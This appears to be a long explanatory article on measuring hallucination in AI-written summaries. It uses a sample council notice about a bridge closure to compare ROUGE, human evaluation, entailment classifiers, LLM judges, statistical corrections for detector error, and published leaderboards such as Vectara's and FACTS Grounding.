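Before this study, researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

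Suppose the human summary of the Fernby notice is "Mill Lane bridge will close for six weeks from 3 March". A model that writes "six months" instead of "six weeks" matches 10 of the 11 words and has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.91. The faithful sentence "The council is shutting the bridge until mid-April" shares only the word "bridge" with the human summary and scores 0.11.

Maynez and colleagues measured how well such scores correlated with their annotators' judgements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. The correlation was 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, did no better at 0.190. A program that tested for entailment reached 0.431.

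When the human summary contains facts from outside the source, ROUGE also gives a higher score to a system that adds the same facts, even though this makes its summary unfaithful. In the example about Zac Goldsmith, the journalist's summary also mentions 2016, so adding the year would raise a system's score. Word overlap can help show whether a summary covers the expected content, but it can't replace a comparison with the source.

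### What published studies leave out

In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, a review presented at the International Natural Language Generation Conference (INLG), Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers use people to assess hallucination. They searched 12,418 papers from 2019 to 2024 and selected 61, which described 64 such evaluations. About half of the evaluations were of summaries.

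Many of the 64 evaluations were impossible to repeat from their published descriptions. Of the 64, 41 gave no information about quality checks such as pilot studies or training, 27 didn't report how well readers agreed, and 18 didn't provide guidelines. Only six included examples for the readers. Five gave no definition of hallucination, and one defined its best score as "no stuff that is not factual". Under a clearer definition, readers were to call an error major if a newspaper would have to print a correction.

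Human evaluation is also becoming proportionally less common. Of the papers that mentioned hallucination, 64% also mentioned human evaluation in 2019, compared with 44% in 2024. Over the same period, the number that mentioned LLM judges rose from 0 to 40.

The review's own sample may not be typical, because it consists of the papers that mentioned the search terms most often. One person extracted the details from each paper, and two authors checked the results afterwards but didn't measure agreement.

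Schmidtová and colleagues recommend using an existing definition where possible and testing any new one in a pilot. The definition should state what readers compare the text with, whether unverifiable claims count as well as contradictions, and which types of error to separate. Researchers should always report agreement and describe their quality checks. Low agreement may reflect a hard task, so reviewers shouldn't reject a careful study because of it. The review also recommends filling in a standard form such as the Human Evaluation Datasheet.

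A newspaper doesn't need the full form for an internal test, but it could record the essentials in a few sentences:

> We drew 200 council notices at random from those we received this year. The model wrote one summary of each, using the attached prompt and settings. Following the attached guidelines, three trained readers checked every claim against the notice alone and marked contradictions and unsupported additions. In 18 summaries (9%, 95% Wilson interval 6% to 14%), at least two readers marked the same claim. Fleiss' kappa for claims was 0.65.

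## Detecting hallucinations automatically

A newspaper can have people check 200 summaries, but it may not be able to afford to have them check every summary it publishes in a year. A detector, a program that compares an output with its source, is faster and cheaper than human checkers but makes more mistakes.

Detectors can miss hallucinations or flag faithful texts. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated texts that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of faithful texts that it does not flag. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so a detector that guesses at random or flags everything scores 50%.

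The main kinds of detector differ in what they would do with this summary of the Fernby notice:

> Mill Lane bridge will close on 3 March and reopen on 14 April. The bus diversion will cost £420,000. Engineers have found cracks in the arches.

The first sentence is faithful because 14 April is six weeks after 3 March. The second is an intrinsic hallucination because the £420,000 is for the repairs. The third is an extrinsic hallucination.

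### Matching names and numbers

The simplest detector lists the names, dates and numbers in the summary and searches the source for each one. Here it finds "Mill Lane", "3 March" and "£420,000" but not "14 April", so it flags the only faithful sentence. It passes the second sentence because the notice contains the amount, and the third because there is nothing to look up.

A name that appears in a summary but not in its source is a useful warning of hallucination. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation* (Akani, Favre and colleagues, 2023), annotators examined such names in automatic summaries of news articles. They could infer 29% of the names from the article, and the other 71% were hallucinations. Akani and colleagues then used the risk of hallucinated names to choose between candidate summaries, which reduced these names with little effect on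 ROUGE scores. The method can't detect when a summary gives a name from the source the wrong role.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a language model, usually a small one, trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first entails the second. Given a new pair, it estimates the probability of entailment. One way to check a summary is to:

1. Split the source into passages that the classifier can handle, and the summary into sentences.
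2. Score every sentence against every passage.
3. Keep the highest score for each sentence.
4. Take the average or the minimum of these scores.

The Fernby notice fits in one passage. Suppose the three summary sentences score 0.85, 0.60 and 0.03. The second scores too high because nearly all its words are in the notice. The average is 0.49 and the minimum is 0.03, so either would flag the summary at a threshold of 0.5. In a longer summary, the average could stay above the threshold despite one bad sentence. The minimum would still fall below it, but a single score that is wrongly low would cause a false alarm.

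Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested detectors that run on a laptop. They used summaries from HaluEval, a collection whose hallucinated versions were deliberately generated with ChatGPT. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, measures of word overlap and similarity scored between 0.47 and 0.56. An entailment classifier scored 0.567 when given only the first 800 characters of each article, about a quarter of a typical one. It scored 0.629 with 1,600 characters, but only 0.577 with 3,200, which is more than it is designed to handle. Splitting the whole article into passages raised the score to 0.683 when the passage scores were averaged and 0.633 when the minimum was used, but required about twenty times as many calls to the classifier.

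Splitting creates another problem, because a claim may depend on facts in two passages. Classifiers also lose accuracy on kinds of text they weren't trained on, as *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) notes. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), entailment scores for 51 clinical trial summaries had a correlation of only 0.304 with human ratings of faithfulness. The correlation was weakest for the rating that covered unsupported claims.

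Some newer classifiers are trained specifically to check generated text. AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples from several related tasks, and MiniCheck on examples generated by a larger language model. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses MiniCheck to compare each summary sentence with the whole source, and reports the share of sentences labelled as supported. If MiniCheck judged the Fernby summary correctly, that share would be one in three.

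### HHEM, the classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, compares a generated text with its source and gives the text a single score from 0 (not supported at all) to 1 (fully supported). On its leaderboard, Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5. The score doesn't show which sentences are unsupported, so an editor who gets 0.2 for the Fernby summary still has to find the errors.

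Vectara's blog post *Hallucination Detection* compares the commercial version, HHEM-2.3, with HHEM-2.1-Open, which anyone can download. On summaries from RAGTruth, the collection of annotated model outputs described earlier, the commercial version's recall was at least 0.758 for every range of source lengths. The open version's recall was never above 0.377, so it missed more than 60% of the hallucinated summaries. Its median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.643, well above the threshold.

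These figures come from the vendor's own post promoting the commercial version. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which Vectara staff co-wrote, the open version did poorly even though its training data included other examples from RAGTruth. Longer sources don't always reduce the open version's recall. In Vectara's comparison, recall fell from 0.526 on short transcripts of media interviews to 0.328 on long ones, but rose from 0.345 to 0.668 on transcripts of meetings.

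### Questions answered from the source

Another kind of detector writes questions about the summary, answers them from the source and compares the answers. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* gives QAGS and FEQA as examples. For the Fernby summary, the questions might be these:

| Question | Answer in the summary | Answer from the notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the bridge close? | 3 March | 3 March | Match |
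| When will the bridge reopen? | 14 April | None | False alarm |
| What will cost £420,000? | The bus diversion | Repairs | Error found |
| What have engineers found? | Cracks | None | Error found |

This finds both hallucinations, but the result depends on the questions. If the program instead generates the question "How much will the bus diversion cost?", it may answer "£420,000", the only amount in the notice, and report a match. It also has to count different wordings, such as "six weeks" and "42 days", as the same answer.

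### Splitting the summary into claims

Detectors can automate the claim-by-claim procedure that human readers use. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a typical version. A language model splits the output into claims that make sense alone, a search finds the most relevant passage for each one, and an entailment classifier scores the pair. The hallucination score is

score = 1 − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

where N is the number of claims and each P is the probability that the passage entails the claim. The Fernby summary has four claims: the closing date, the reopening date, the cost of the diversion and the cracks. If their probabilities are 0.98, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.03, the score is 0.42. The separate probabilities are more useful to an editor because they point to the cracks. They should also be kept for comparing models, since, as *CHI* (2026) points out, a single score treats three wrong names and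 three wrong numbers as the same result.

Splitting text into smaller claims doesn't always make detection more accurate. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to split claims into smaller ones, and the average scores of ten detectors changed by half a point or less out of 100. The test items were already individual claims, which may explain the small effect. For whole summaries in *FaithBench*, checking claim by claim raised the open HHEM's balanced accuracy from 52.6% to 66.7%. But across four collections, its average rose by only 1.3 points, and the largest MiniCheck model's average fell by 2.3.

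Some well-known tools of this kind, including FActScore and SAFE, check claims against outside material such as Wikipedia or web pages, not against the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses them this way to score summaries. They measure whether a claim is factual, so they could pass "The bridge dates from 1887" even if the editor had allowed nothing beyond the notice.

### LLM judges

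An LLM judge needs only a prompt containing the source, the text and a definition of hallucination. The strict prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) covers one sentence at a time and includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". The prompt in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* covers a whole summary, and the judge must give a reason and quote the first hallucination it finds. The quote would help an editor locate the false cost of the diversion, but the reply would not include the cracks.

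LLM judges can handle context better than small classifiers, but they cost more. Si and colleagues compared detectors on 12 test sets using macro-F1, which weights hallucinated and faithful claims equally. GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1 out of 100, MiniCheck 80.7 and AlignScore 75.6. Their own detector, FaithLens, averaged 86.4 and also generates explanations for its verdicts. Its 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but checking 1,200 items cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

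An overall score can hide large differences in the errors that judges make. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Sol with five decision models, which return a verdict and a probability but no written explanation. The table gives results for three of the six judges on 2,675 RAGTruth texts, which include summaries, answers to questions and texts written from data.

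| Judge | Hallucinated texts missed | Faithful texts flagged | Balanced accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |

GPT-6 Sol would suit a newspaper that has an editor review every flagged summary, because it misses few hallucinations. However, the editor would also have to read many faithful summaries. pplx would flag few faithful summaries, but almost a third of the hallucinated ones would be published without review.

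### FaithJudge and the value of labelled examples

FaithJudge is an LLM judge that is given other summaries of the same source, as labelled by people. *FaithBench* has ten summaries of each passage, so the researchers gave the judge nine of them, with the hallucinated words marked and labelled, and asked it to judge the tenth. They repeated this for every summary and compared the verdicts with the human labels.

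The table gives the best balanced accuracy of each detector on *FaithBench*, from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| FaithJudge with o3-mini-high | 84.0% |
| FaithJudge with GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini-high without labelled examples | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o without labelled examples | 65.9% |
| AlignScore-large | 62.8% |
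| MiniCheck (355 million parameters) | 61.6% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 60.1% |

The same language model gained about 14 or 15 points when it had labelled examples. With more examples, the judge caught more hallucinations but also raised slightly more false alarms. A majority vote of several models did no better than o3-mini-high alone.

These figures leave out summaries that most annotators labelled benign or questionable. FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries. But it flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries, so it was neither consistently strict nor consistently lenient about them. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to HHEM and a few other detectors, because the researchers chose *FaithBench* passages on which those detectors disagreed.

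FaithJudge needs human labels for every source, so it is impractical for a newspaper that summarises a new notice each day. It is better suited to a fixed test. For example, the newspaper could label ten summaries of each of 50 old notices and reuse the labels whenever it considers a new model.

### When the judge knows more than the source

A judge also has knowledge from its own training, which can make an unsupported statement seem supported. Qi, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) by adding descriptions to correct news summaries. If a summary mentioned Belfast, they might add "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but absent from the article, or "a city in America", which is false. Other summaries had no addition. The judges had to sort 1,336 summaries into these three groups.

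GPT-4o scored 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference. In 19 of the 30 mistakes examined from the step-by-step test (63.3%), it reported no hallucination because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the added information was faithful.

Giving the judge outside evidence and relevant passages from the article corrected nine of the 19. A version that checked the article first and then searched for whatever was missing corrected 11. All the additions had the same grammatical form, and GPT-4o is now old, so the percentages may not apply to current judges. The bias is probably strongest for well-known facts, so a judge would be more likely to overlook an unsupported description of Belfast than one of a village bridge.

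If the task forbids additions, the prompt should therefore state that even true ones count as hallucinations. It can also require the judge to quote the source words that support each claim. A program can then check that those words are in the source.

### Small changes of meaning

Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, tested whether judges detect a small change in an otherwise faithful summary. They had language models choose a few words in a correct summary, replace them with something inconsistent with the source and explain the error. They discarded simple edits that changed a date or number or replaced a word with its opposite. The final set had 2,121 inconsistent summaries from ten fields, including news, podcasts and sales calls, and 2,120 consistent ones.

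The most accurate of more than 20 models judged about 73% of the summaries correctly, compared with 57.4% for AlignScore and 60.0% for MiniCheck. All the models missed the same 60 inconsistent summaries, which mainly contained unsupported information, wrong inferences or subtle shifts in meaning. A similar error about Fernby would be "The council may close Mill Lane bridge", which turns a definite plan into a possibility.

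A high detection rate can be misleading here too. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 87.2% of the inconsistent summaries, but its overall accuracy was only 53.7%. Since half the summaries were consistent, it must have flagged about 80% of those as well.

Judges sometimes flagged a summary for the wrong reason. On a joint score that required both detection and a correct explanation, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, got 0.49 out of 1. Thorat and colleagues examined 350 explanations that were wrong or only partly right. Of these, 45.4% pointed to an unrelated part of the text, and 15.4% cited missing details instead of an error. An editor who follows such an explanation could delete a correct sentence and leave the hallucination in place.

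The models in this test are out of date, and researchers planted the errors. Planted errors can be much easier to detect than those that models produce naturally. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that scored 99.6% on planted hallucinations from HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on natural ones. *SummExecEdit* was designed to avoid obvious errors, but it still can't show how often a detector would catch a particular model's mistakes.

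### Correcting a rate for the detector's errors

If a detector flags 100 of 1,000 summaries, the hallucination rate isn't necessarily 10%. Some of the flagged summaries are faithful, and some hallucinated ones are missing from the count. If t is the true rate, the detector should flag this share:

observed rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

The first part is the hallucinations it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for t gives

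true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With an observed rate of 10% and an assumed specificity of 0.95, the true rate depends on the detector's sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.76, roughly the lowest that Vectara reports for its commercial detector on RAGTruth summaries, the true rate is 0.05 / 0.71, or 7%. At 0.377, the highest for the open version, it is 0.05 / 0.327, or 15%. The observed rate is therefore too high in the first case and about a third too low in the second.

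Two judges can produce very different hallucination rates for the same summaries. If 10% of a newspaper's summaries were hallucinated and the judges made errors at the same rates as in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol would flag 35% of the summaries and pplx would flag 10%. pplx's figure is right only because its misses and false alarms cancel out. If the true rate were 30%, pplx would flag 23%.

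Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error balance when the true rate is

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

For a specificity of 0.95, this is 17% with a sensitivity of 0.76 and 7% with a sensitivity of 0.377.

The correction becomes unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). At exactly 1, the detector flags faithful and hallucinated texts equally often, and the formula divides by zero. With a sensitivity of 0.377 and a specificity of 0.95, a one-percentage-point error in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by about three points.

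The formula can also give a negative rate. If the detector flags 3% of summaries but its assumed specificity is 0.95, false alarms alone should have produced nearly 5%. The specificity is then probably higher than assumed, or the sample was unusual. A rate near zero is also little evidence that the texts are faithful if the detector rarely catches errors, as *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service agents, points out.

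### Validating a detector on one's own texts

Published error rates may not apply to council notices. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT judges caught 9.3% of the hallucinations in one set of mental-health conversations and 1.6% in another. To measure a detector's errors on its own texts, a newspaper can take these steps:

1. Collect natural outputs from the model, prompt and kinds of source that it will use.
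2. Have people label them without seeing the detector's verdicts.
3. Use one part of the labelled texts to choose the detector's prompt and threshold.
4. Measure sensitivity and specificity on the other part.
5. Read the missed hallucinations to see what kinds of error they are.
6. Run the detector on the remaining texts, correct the observed rate and report it with its uncertainty.

The third and fourth steps need different texts because a threshold fitted to one set will look better on that set than on others. The human labels and the detector's prompt must also follow the task's rule on true additions, because a mismatch like the one Valjakka and colleagues tested would look like detector error.

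A random sample may contain too few hallucinations to measure sensitivity well. If 18 of 200 summaries contain hallucinations and the detector catches 14 of them, its sensitivity is 78%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 55% to 91%. One solution is to label equal numbers of flagged and passed texts, as *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) did with claims from AI search tools. The sensitivity calculation then has to account for how the texts were chosen.

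For example, suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 summaries. People check all 100 flagged summaries and a random 100 of the 900 that passed, and find hallucinations in 60 of the flagged summaries and three of the passed ones. The 100 passed summaries they checked represent all 900, so the detector probably missed about 27 hallucinated summaries. Its sensitivity is therefore 60/87, or 69%. Calculating it as 60/63, or 95%, would be wrong because that leaves out the passed summaries nobody checked. The hallucination rate is 87/1,000, or 8.7%, and needs no further correction for these 1,000 summaries.

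For later batches, the newspaper can use the correction formula with the measured sensitivity and specificity. Both are estimates, so the interval around the corrected rate has to include their uncertainty as well as that of the new sample. If n is the number of new texts, and people have labelled m₁ hallucinated and m₀ faithful ones, the approximate standard error of the true rate t is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)

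where p is the observed rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The 95% interval is roughly t plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment that makes the interval more reliable, and they provide code to calculate it.

Suppose the newspaper has labelled 50 hallucinated and 150 faithful summaries. The detector flags 38 of the hallucinated ones and seven of the faithful ones. It then flags 200 of 2,000 new summaries. The corrected hallucination rate is 7.5%, with an interval of about 2% to 12%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most summaries are faithful and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all of those. If the newspaper had labelled 600 faithful summaries and found the same error rates, the interval would be about 4% to 11%.

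The detector has to make errors at the same rates on the new summaries as on the labelled ones, although the hallucination rate itself can differ. The detector may miss more hallucinations if a new model makes subtler mistakes or if the notices are longer. The newspaper should therefore label a fresh sample whenever it changes the writing model, the prompt, the detector or the kind of source.

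## How often models hallucinate in summaries

A newspaper choosing a model to summarise council notices can look up published hallucination rates before it runs its own test. The best-known rates come from the leaderboard of Vectara, the company behind the detector HHEM. A secondary listing of the board, dated 22 October 2026, includes these:

| Model | Developer | Summaries counted as hallucinated |
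|---|---|---|
| A specialised model | Ant Group | 1.8% |
| V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 9.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 12.1% |

A rate of 8.7% means that about one summary in eleven fails. Three of the best-known models come last, which may be surprising. The figures depend heavily on the test. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 1.4% on the articles that Vectara used until 2025 and 15.1% on the ones that replaced them.

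### How Vectara calculates a rate

Vectara sends every model the same articles with the same prompt. HHEM then scores the summaries, and any that score below 0.5 count as hallucinated.

The prompt requires strict compression, with a concise, factual summary that keeps the passage's tone and is no longer than 20% of the original. It also includes the instruction "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The prompt is meant for texts longer than the 22-word Fernby notice, whose summary could be only four words long, such as "Mill Lane bridge closing".

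If a model can't summarise a passage, for example because the text is unreadable, it has to reply with a fixed sentence. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports a separate answer rate, the share of articles that the model did summarise. If A is the answer rate and h is the hallucination rate, the share of all articles for which the model produces a summary that passes is

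A × (1 − h)

A model can have a lower hallucination rate than another and still produce fewer passing summaries, because it answers less often. In August 2025, Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1% and an answer rate of 89.5%, so it produced a passing summary for about 89% of articles. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% but answered every time, so it produced a passing summary for 98.5%. Refusals may have little to do with an article's difficulty, because words in harmless news stories set off some companies' content filters. Vectara's charts of the best models on the new articles include only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

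Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and one of its models, Mockingbird 2 Echo, ranked fifth on the August 2025 leaderboard, with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. It keeps the current articles private, which prevents developers from training on them but also means outsiders can't check HHEM's results.

### From short news stories to long documents

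The old test used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. The 12 August 2025 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* gives rates for only the 831 documents that every model summarised. The test's prompt told the model to rely only on the passage, but set no length limit and didn't mention inferences.

By then the test could hardly separate the best models. The top 25 all had rates below 2%, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than two years old. The gap between first place (0.6%) and 25th (1.9%) was about 11 summaries. The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5's 1.4% rate runs from 0.8% to 2.5%, which includes the rates of most of the top 25.

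In November 2025, Vectara switched to 7,731 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 words. With this many articles, the margin of error for a rate of 10% is about 0.7 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be due to the detector.

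Vectara classes 3,792 of the articles as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. One low-complexity article is a personal essay about panic attacks. A summary of it can be vague about details and still be faithful. One high-complexity article comes from the manual for an electronic device, and explains which groups of pins determine how the device starts up and what it does if the first method fails. Naming the wrong group of pins in a summary is an intrinsic hallucination, and a model could make that kind of mistake in nearly every phrase.

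Models consistently had higher hallucination rates on the complex articles. Rates also differed between fields, though not in the same way for every model, and generally rose with article length. *FaithBench* showed the opposite trend for length, but nearly all of its passages were short. A model may be more likely to invent details when the source is very short, and to lose track of the source's details when it is very long.

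Another weakness of the comparison by length is that summaries can be up to a fifth as long as the original, so longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. Testing whether long sources cause errors by themselves would require summaries of the same length from short and long articles. Complexity, field and length may also overlap, since a technical manual is likely to be both difficult and long.

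### Why GPT-5's rate rose from 1.4% to 15.1%

A harder test should raise everyone's rate, but some models' rates rose far more than others:

| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% | 15.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |

Longer summaries probably explain part of the increase for GPT-5. If it made independent errors at the same rate per claim on both sets, its summaries would need about 11.6 times as many claims for its hallucination rate to rise from 1.4% to 15.1%. Its summaries averaged 96 words on the old articles, so they would have to average about 1,100 on the new ones. The prompt allows a summary that long only if the article has at least 5,500 words, so GPT-5 probably also made more errors per claim, or HHEM flagged a larger share of its claims.

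Harder texts may not fully explain the extra errors per claim, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate rose by only 0.4 points on the same texts. Familiarity with the old articles may have helped some models more than others. CNN and Daily Mail stories are widely available, and Vectara published the old documents with the models' summaries, so developers could have trained on them.

The detector's error rate may also differ between models. An imperfect detector can flag a faithful summary that rewords the source heavily or draws a correct conclusion from it. Such false alarms can't be common for every model, because HHEM flagged only 1.8% of the Ant Group model's summaries. But they could be rare for a model that copies phrases from the article and common for one that rewrites them. The August 2025 board used HHEM version 2.1, and Vectara has since released version 2.3.

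Another test from Vectara's researchers shows how much depends on the method. FaithJudge, the LLM judge that compares a text with human-labelled examples, has its own leaderboard. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for some of the models on the old Vectara board:

| Model | Old Vectara board | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.52% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.85% |
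| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.05% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% | 9.78% |

GPT-4o's rate is ten times as high under FaithJudge as on the old board, so such jumps aren't limited to models like GPT-5. The order also changes, with DeepSeek-R1-0528 having the highest rate of the six on the old board and the lowest under FaithJudge. These columns differ in more than the judge, because FaithJudge also covers answers to questions and texts written from data. Even so, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives the limitations of existing detection methods as the reason for developing FaithJudge, while Vectara's newer board still relies on HHEM.

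GPT-5's two rates are best read as results for different kinds of document. The old articles are closer in length to council notices, so the ranking on the new articles may not be the right guide for a newspaper that summarises such notices. The results on the new articles are more relevant to a solicitor who needs summaries of long contracts.

### Why small models can beat stronger ones

On the old articles, size helped only up to a point. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models come in seven sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training:

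| Parameters | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 15.8% |
| 3 billion | 7.0% |
| 7 billion | 2.8% |
| 14 billion | 4.2% |
| 32 billion | 3.0% |
| 72 billion | 4.3% |

A very small model struggles to write a coherent summary. Once a model can follow a short news story, extra knowledge and skill at difficult problems don't help it repeat what is in the story, and may even give it more to add. Size made almost no difference among the later Qwen3 models. The 0.6-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 3.7%, compared with 2.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

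Writing shorter summaries also helps a model get a lower hallucination rate. GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, wrote 58 words on average and had a rate of 1.3%, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote 107 words and had a rate of 4.2%. If Claude had made errors at the same rate per word but stopped at 58 words, its rate would have been about 2.3%, so length accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. But short summaries don't guarantee a low rate. Google's older Flan-T5-large averaged only 21 words and had a rate of 18.3%.

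The leaderboard doesn't measure whether a summary covers the important points or is well written. "Mill Lane bridge will close" would pass, although it leaves out the date and the diversion. Chae and colleagues' tests with random sentences suggest that a summary copied word for word from the article would pass too. A developer can therefore get a very low hallucination rate by training a model to stay close to the wording of the source. Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B led the old leaderboard with a rate of 0.6%, but that figure doesn't show how good its summaries are.

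### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, checks whether a response is useful as well as whether the source supports it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document from the web. The documents average 2,500 tokens and go up to 32,000. Some requests are for summaries, and others for rewritten documents or detailed answers to questions. In one example, the document reports a study of pregnancies in older women, and the user asks for the outcomes for three kinds of complication. Each request comes with an instruction to use only the document. The researchers excluded creative writing and anything that needs expert knowledge or mathematics.

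About half of the requests are public and the rest are private. LLM judges apply two tests to each response:

1. Does it address the request? A response that doesn't is ineligible and scores zero.
2. Does the document or the request support every claim that needs support? One unsupported claim is enough to fail.

The eligibility check is meant to catch responses that may be faithful but don't answer the request. For example, a user might ask why revenue fell and get "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." A similar response to a request for a Fernby summary would be "The council has announced some changes to local travel."

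In the original version, three judges had to agree before a response became ineligible, so the check removed only the worst responses. A response could leave out a great deal and still be eligible. The check lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most and dropped from first place to second.

The three judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score was the average of their verdicts, because judges tend to rate their own output more highly. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than other models' responses. The judges also differed in strictness. Before the eligibility check, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69.2% of the public responses from o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, while GPT-4o accepted 50.1%.

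The current version keeps the same requests but has new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and a revised prompt for them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report these scores for grounding:

| Model | Responses judged faithful and eligible |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
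| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the models in second, third and fourth place are effectively tied. Two of those three, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are also the judges. Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead by March 2026, with 76.17%.

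The grounding score is the relevant one for choosing a summariser, but news reports sometimes quote the overall FACTS score instead. The overall score averages grounding with three other tests, which cover questions about images, questions answered from memory and questions that need a web search. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score in 2025 (68.8) but was only fourth for grounding.

A grounding score of 69.6% doesn't mean that GPT-5 hallucinated in 30.4% of its responses, because some of the failures were ineligible and the judges make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had labelled. The reported precision and recall imply these results:

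| Judge | Unfaithful responses missed | Faithful responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

The result for o3 shows that it would be unsafe to put these error rates into the correction formula from the previous section. If all of o3's responses had been unfaithful, judges with these error rates would have rejected about 58% of them, but the judges actually failed 64%. Either many of o3's responses were ineligible, or the judges were stricter with them than with the responses in the validation set.

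Scores from the two versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. The best score was 83.6% with the original judges and 74.2% with the new ones, even though the models had improved. The requests were the same, so stricter judging probably explains the drop.

### Do reasoning models add inferences?

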